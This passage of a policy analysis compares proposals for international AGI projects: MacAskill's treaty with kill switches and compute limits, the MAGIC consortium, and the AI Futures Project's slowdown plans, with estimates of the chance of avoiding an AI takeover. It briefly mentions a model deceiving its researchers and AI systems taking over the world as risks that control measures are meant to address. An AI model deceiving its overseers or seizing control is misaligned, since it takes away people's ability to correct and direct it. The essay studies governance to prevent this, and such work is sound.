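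Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty does not. Without that requirement, the United States could make even major decisions alone if companies bought the whole 23%. Companies' shares carry no votes, so the United States would then have at least 67.5% of the votes. The project could act faster, but US allies would have less reason to join.

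The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI. If it hired only one, it could avoid most of the delay from merging research teams. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. All the founders' leaders would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could put a model back together.

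These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI, but they could also delay it. MacAskill doesn't say whether a single founder could use the kill switches. If it could, a dispute with any of the nine governments might stop the work. In footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he concedes that the United States might not accept the switches and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

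### What outsiders could still build

Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's permission to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the training compute of Grok 4. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that they weren't making the model able to "meaningfully automate" AI research. MacAskill would let the project change the limit as methods improved.

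Countries outside the project that respected the limit and didn't attack members would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and promises that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

So the project would have to be faster only than countries that refused to cooperate, because the companies it left out couldn't legally build competing systems.

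In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues for a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered viruses. Companies could still build large models for uses like forecasting, education or policy advice. He thinks this limit would make the plan more acceptable to industry and reduce other countries' incentive to race.

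He also thinks the rule could be enforced, because only a handful of developers can afford such large training runs. The project could test these developers' models repeatedly during training, or require the developers to employ its supervisors. Developers who broke the rule could lose the right to train models or go to prison.

One reader doubted that a clear line could be drawn around AI that does AI research. MacAskill answers in the note that financial fraud is illegal even though the law can't define every form of it. The comparison fits a company that secretly builds an automated researcher, but it fits less well for coding assistants, which companies already sell and which already speed up AI research. A strict rule would forbid large new versions of those products, while a loose one would let outsiders keep automating their own research.

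Outsiders could also build more capable models over time without exceeding a fixed limit on compute. If better methods make training ten times more efficient each year, after two years a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could produce a model that would once have taken 10²⁹. The project would have better methods too, so it could keep its lead, but outsiders' models could still become dangerous unless the project lowered the limit.

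### Earlier AGI as a price worth paying

In addition to restraint, MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which equals 10 to 20 months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and writes that he would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for developers having more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start.

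He explains in a footnote that he expects AI systems to do most safety work once they are good enough researchers. A month's delay after that point would be worth more than a month's delay now, so he would go faster at first to have more time later.

The larger runs would mostly help against countries that refused to sign. If everyone obeyed the treaty, the project could train models of the size companies had already planned and still stay ahead. If China refused to sign, the project would need a larger lead over China before it could safely stop.

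MacAskill thinks governments could make the larger training runs possible by promising to buy chips years in advance, ordering power plants and waiving environmental restrictions. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by 2030, and thinks governments would find it politically hard to spend that much on one project, let alone $10 trillion. He would therefore like the project to start fairly soon.

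Cost-sharing would help less than the number of members suggests. If the United States would have spent the same amount alone, money from the other eight founders would increase the budget by 29%, which equals about two months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate. If outside investors also bought the whole 23%, the budget would be 73% larger than the American contribution, which equals almost five months of growth. Most of the money for a tenfold increase would still have to come from the United States.

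International funding can also complicate a project. Belfield compares an allied AI project to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help pay for. Countries that contribute more get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. He notes that the programme is notorious for going over budget and missing deadlines. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat also tied contracts to members' investments, but gave a country its share of contracts only if its companies offered a competitive price and quality.

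### How long a treaty would take

Countries have sometimes set up international organisations quickly, but rarely in less than a year:

| Agreement | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, provisional | Proposal in December 1949 | 11 countries signed | About 26 months |
| Intelsat, interim | US law in August 1962 | Founders signed | 24 months |
| Intelsat, permanent | Talks began in February 1969 | Agreements took effect | 48 months |
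| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal in 2025 | 29 countries signed | About a year |

The dates for CERN come from Seifert and those for Intelsat from Forethought. The most recent of these bodies, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is based in Shanghai. China says the organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Governments can agree to this aim much more easily than to limits on the AI they may build.

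Forethought's Intelsat report, which Rose Hadshar co-wrote, explains that the interim agreement came quickly partly because the United States negotiated with only a few allies and left the hardest questions for later. MacAskill copies both ideas. The final terms of his treaty would be due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

The United States also had a large technological lead over its allies in the 1960s. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they couldn't. For AGI, however, the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips. The Intelsat report concedes that allies with more bargaining power may hold out for better terms. A worldwide project could take longer still. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a project might need unprecedented coordination,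 and that a country whose membership was essential could gain great influence over whether existing limits on AI stayed in place.

MacAskill's proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on new training runs might be out of date before anyone signed it. If negotiations took two years, the leading companies' compute would grow 16-fold at its recent rate. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would be more than 25 times the limit by January 2028. Companies would then hold older models much larger than any they could legally train. The project could keep its lead by hiring the company with the best model, but its rivals would still have their own older models.

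Negotiations would leave the project less time to affect what happened, but they wouldn't delay AGI itself, because companies would keep working. If companies would reach AGI in four years, and the treaty took two years and new data centres another two, the project's larger training runs would start too late. Limits on outsiders could take effect as soon as the treaty did, so they could still help during the remaining two years.

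Some construction could begin during the talks. The American company that managed Intelsat ordered the first satellite before the allies signed and launched it eight months after they signed. The United States could likewise order chips for an AGI project early, if it were willing to pay before knowing who would join.

Intelsat is weak evidence that an international project would be faster than a company. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellite network, and Forethought says that letting AT&T build it would probably have been the fastest way to get an international system. But the American government also wanted to reach developing countries, and the military wanted satellites that worked with simple ground stations. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade, helped by interim agreements that ruled out separate regional systems.

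### Whether the leaders would agree

The United States has the most to lose from sharing control. MacAskill thinks it might still join an international project to get its allies' money, researchers and chipmaking equipment. He also lists threats other countries could make, including withholding that equipment, closing their markets to American AI or building a rival project. If those threats were serious, a US-only project could be slower than an international one, even if the international one had no advantage over today's companies.

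MacAskill admits that such threats seem far-fetched now. He thinks American leaders would be more likely to agree if they expected an intelligence explosion, but that they will more likely compare AI to electricity or the internet. They might change their minds only when AGI was close, leaving little time to negotiate. He therefore suggests that other democracies could form a coalition before approaching Washington, and that researchers could work out the details of the treaty in advance.

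Forethought's series also includes a proposal for the United States to pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses an agreed threshold, so that countries can draft treaties. Since the Intelsat talks took two years, a month would probably be enough only if diplomats had settled most of the text beforehand.

Brundage argues that companies might join a project to avoid nationalisation or strict regulation, to gain prestige and business, or because they believe it is right. At least one leading company seems willing to accept some limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up. For OpenAI, this would be a smaller concession than giving up its chips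 or its right to train the largest models, and it wouldn't require a pooled project.

MacAskill still tentatively considers an international project feasible and desirable, but he has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems will speed up AI research only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe. Slower progress would give governments more time to negotiate. It would also weaken his main reason for wanting a monopoly, that its leaders could slow down during an intelligence explosion.

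## The MAGIC consortium, a single project meant to go slower

Brundage and MacAskill want a project that gains enough of a lead to be able to slow down. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes one that would go slowly from the start. MAGIC would be an international laboratory and the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its main task would be to build powerful models, putting safety ahead of speed.

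Member countries would run the laboratory together, keep it under very tight security and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues describe how a single project could slow development, but they don't assess how likely governments are to agree to one.

### Rules for outsiders and for MAGIC

Nobody outside MAGIC could legally train a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Member countries would order cloud providers to block larger runs, since almost all AI companies get their computing power from them. Members would also track advanced chips and stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Companies could still build narrow systems for jobs such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud.

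This limit was strict even in 2023, when OpenAI had already used about 20 times as much compute to train GPT-4. MacAskill's limit is 1,000 times higher. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that treaty proposals would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Two other proposals they reviewed also reserve the riskiest work for one international laboratory.

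MAGIC's researchers would begin by experimenting with models about as capable as GPT-4. They would look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. Their first goal would be to match existing models with a design they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make it more capable. If they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

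One candidate is a "cognitive emulation", which would imitate human-like ways of thinking so that its makers could predict its limits. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there isn't much evidence yet for safer designs of this kind, so MAGIC could spend many years on its first goal. In the meantime, they expect it to produce narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

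### Why slowness would cost no lead

Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax", meaning they will do less than unsafe ones with the same resources. If a safe design needed ten times as much compute to reach a given ability, and compute grew fourfold a year, a company that chose it would fall 20 months behind a competitor that didn't. With a ban on outside development, MAGIC could accept the same delay because it would have no competitors.

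Miotti (2025) makes the same case for safety research in *Taking control*, a companion report he first published with Akash Wasil in 2023 for Britain's AI Safety Summit. He argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let MAGIC study how to control powerful AI without getting caught in a race to build it. MAGIC's researchers could spend a year finding out why a model had deceived them, while a company might have to release the model before its own researchers had finished.

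Hausenloy and colleagues offer unleaded petrol as a precedent. It was less competitive than leaded petrol at first, but overtook it after governments forced lead out of the market. The comparison supports the claim that a ban can help a safer product replace a worse one. It is weaker evidence of how long that would take for AGI, because refiners knew how to make unleaded petrol and nobody yet knows how to make a provably safe AGI.

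MAGIC would depend on a ban to restrain its rivals rather than on working faster than they do, so the ban would have to remain effective for as long as the research took.

### A limit that has to keep falling

Like MacAskill's limit, MAGIC's would allow more capable models as methods improved, so Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time. Miotti wants members to discuss changes at least once a year. A limit set too high would let someone build AGI outside MAGIC, and one set too low would hold up harmless work, although Miotti's report mistakenly swaps these two effects.

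The table shows how far the limit would have to fall to keep the same ability out of reach, and how many H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could reach it.

| Years after the ban | Limit if methods improve threefold a year | Chips needed | Limit if methods improve tenfold a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 for 29 days | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 for 29 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 100 for 11 days | 10²¹ | 1 for 29 days |
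| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 10 for 12 days | 10¹⁹ | 1 for 7 hours |

A cloud provider can easily notice a customer using 1,000 chips for a month, but no inspector could check what every chip in the world did on a given afternoon. At the faster rate, the ban would become unenforceable within about five years.

The faster rate is probably too pessimistic, because the ban would itself slow the search for better methods. Companies would stop running the huge experiments that uncover some of these methods, and researchers would have less reason to look for others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing to outlaw dangerous research as well as large training runs. If these bans slowed a threefold yearly improvement to a tenth of its pace, the limit would need to fall by only about 10% a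 year. They still warn that new methods could weaken their agreement.

MAGIC could also undermine the limit through its own discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that it might find ways to get the same ability from smaller models of today's opaque kind. If it learned to match GPT-4 with a twentieth of the compute and the method leaked, any company could legally build a model as capable as GPT-4. Someone who broke the ban could apply the method to a much larger model. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries.

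### How long the ban would have to last

Miotti proposes a second, lower limit, above which a company would have to convince a regulator that its model was safe before building it. Governments would set up a "kill switch", a procedure for quickly ordering companies or cloud providers to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would practise using it every few months, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips.

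These measures would work well against a known company in a member country. A secret project is harder to stop, and it would need only a small share of the world's chips. Someone who hid 1% of the 16 million or so H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could do about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, slightly more than xAI used for Grok 4. If MAGIC were still trying to build a provably safe GPT-4, the secret project would be well ahead of it.

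The agreement could also collapse. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that an international slowdown would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 35% chance over five years would become 58% over ten.

So MAGIC could take its time over more capable models, but it would have to make progress on safety before the ban failed. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralisation could be inefficient and limit innovation, and that a diversity of research groups "would likely yield faster progress in advanced AI safety". This last concession is more serious than they suggest, because safety is the research MAGIC most needs to finish. Hadshar and Davidson have a broader worry, that a merger would reduce the variety of research in general.

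Suppose a single laboratory has a 10% chance each year of finding a way to prove advanced AI safe, and the ban fails at the lower of Lifland's rates. The laboratory then has about a 55% chance of succeeding before the ban fails. If several independent groups could raise the yearly chance to 20%, their chance of succeeding in time would be 72%. The 10% and 20% figures are invented, but they show why a project designed to be slow would still benefit from fast safety research.

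As a partial remedy, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each setting its own scientific direction, and researchers wouldn't all have to move to one site. Outsiders could keep working on basic safety problems, perhaps with computing power borrowed from MAGIC. But each additional laboratory would add another place where secrets could leak.

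### Pressure on the monopoly to hurry

MAGIC's members could push it to go faster even though, as a monopoly, it would have no competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries to join partly for a share of the enormous economic value that controllable general-purpose AI could create. A government that had closed its own AI industry in return for that share might lose patience if MAGIC paused for ten years. New medicines from the narrow scientific tools would help keep members satisfied, though some governments might want larger economic gains.

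Fear of cheating would add to the pressure. If American intelligence suspected a secret project in China, the United States would want MAGIC to stay ahead of it. But MAGIC's rule requires it to stop whenever it can't prove a design safe, so the members would have to choose between following the rule and staying ahead.

Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether MAGIC had broken its own rule. Its staff would work in separate groups and could go to prison for revealing classified information. Miotti wants the evidence to convince both researchers and world leaders before MAGIC builds more powerful systems. This would offer some protection, but the leaders would depend heavily on what the researchers told them.

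In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, arguing that an honest reading of safety research will probably favour backing off, but that humans are more likely to push on. Soares was criticising a different plan, but MAGIC also depends on people stopping when the evidence shows they should.

A fixed ceiling on training compute would leave less room for judgement about when to stop. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and forbid anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above GPT-4's training compute. The laboratory's managers couldn't raise the ceiling, but member governments could agree to change the treaty.

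### A slowdown with dozens of companies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a plan for delay that doesn't put development in a single laboratory. It illustrates what its six authors call Plan A with a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

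In the scenario Hamamoto (2026) describes in *What Is AI 2040?*, countries declare their chips, inspectors visit one another's data centres, and all new training stops for about a year. When training restarts, companies have to make nearly all their AI research public, though customers' use of the models stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the companies stop making it more capable until 2040 and work on whether it can be trusted.

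This is close to MAGIC's rule of expanding slowly and stopping when safety is in doubt, but many developers follow it at the same time. Because they publish their methods, a rival or an outside auditor can spot a dangerous experiment and warn others. Publishing also removes much of the advantage of rushing, since competitors can copy a company's discoveries.

Lifland compared Plan A with the main alternatives. Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's estimates of how long each would stretch the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the authors.

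| Plan | Who builds frontier AI | Length of that period | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | Dozens of companies in many countries | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | One merged US project | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | Separate companies | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
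| C: the leading company uses some of its lead | Separate companies | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Separate companies | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

In Plan B, the president merges the workers, chips and methods of the major American laboratories. Lifland estimates that this gives one or two more years than racing, while Plan A gives five without a merger. Plan A also allows about a million researcher-years of safety research, compared with 200 in the race.

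Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. They also don't isolate the effect of merging, because Plan B involves sabotage and a hostile China, whereas MAGIC would ideally include China. A single international laboratory under a verified agreement might do as well as Plan A or better. Still, if dozens of companies can delay superintelligence by a decade under an agreement that binds them all, delay doesn't by itself require a single project.

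The AI Futures Project also describes a Plan S, which halts frontier development indefinitely and so needs no project. MAGIC is roughly Plan S with one exempt laboratory. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but expects the halt to collapse within about a decade. By then, researchers would have made less progress on safety because they would have had only older models to study. That is a good argument for letting at least one developer continue, and MAGIC would do so with fewer developers to monitor than Plan A.

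Having fewer developers would matter most if the agreement broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that Plan A would leave countries with huge numbers of chips and highly capable AI, ready for a sudden race. The AI Futures Project would address this by putting each superpower's new data centres where the other could destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Forethought replies that even a few days' delay in destroying them could be fatal. Under MAGIC, a country that left the agreement would first have to train a powerful model or steal one. That could take months, giving other countries more time to respond.

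### What Miotti wants now

Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but they still haven't. xAI has since trained Grok 4 with 500 times the compute his limit would have allowed. If governments created MAGIC today, its first task would be much harder, because to match existing models it would have to prove the safety of systems far more capable than GPT-4.

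He kept the idea of a central laboratory for a while. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build stable international institutions, and then develop powerful AI under human control. A reader on LessWrong described the plan's central body, GUARD, as a kind of Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that it could be more productive if it sold shares and subscriptions. GUARD would then also have to please investors, which would give it another reason to hurry.

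By June 2026 Miotti's emphasis had changed. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition enforced by monitoring, export controls and sanctions, and doesn't mention a joint laboratory. Miotti sees no technical way in sight for people to control AI far more capable than themselves. He was writing only for himself, not for Hausenloy and Dennis, and he doesn't reject MAGIC.

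A ban without a laboratory would remove the danger that a monopoly laboratory might rush its work, but the deadline would be the same. Miotti warns that within a few years, better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence so cheap to build that nobody could monitor it. Someone would have to learn how to control such systems before then, and Miotti no longer says who would do that work.
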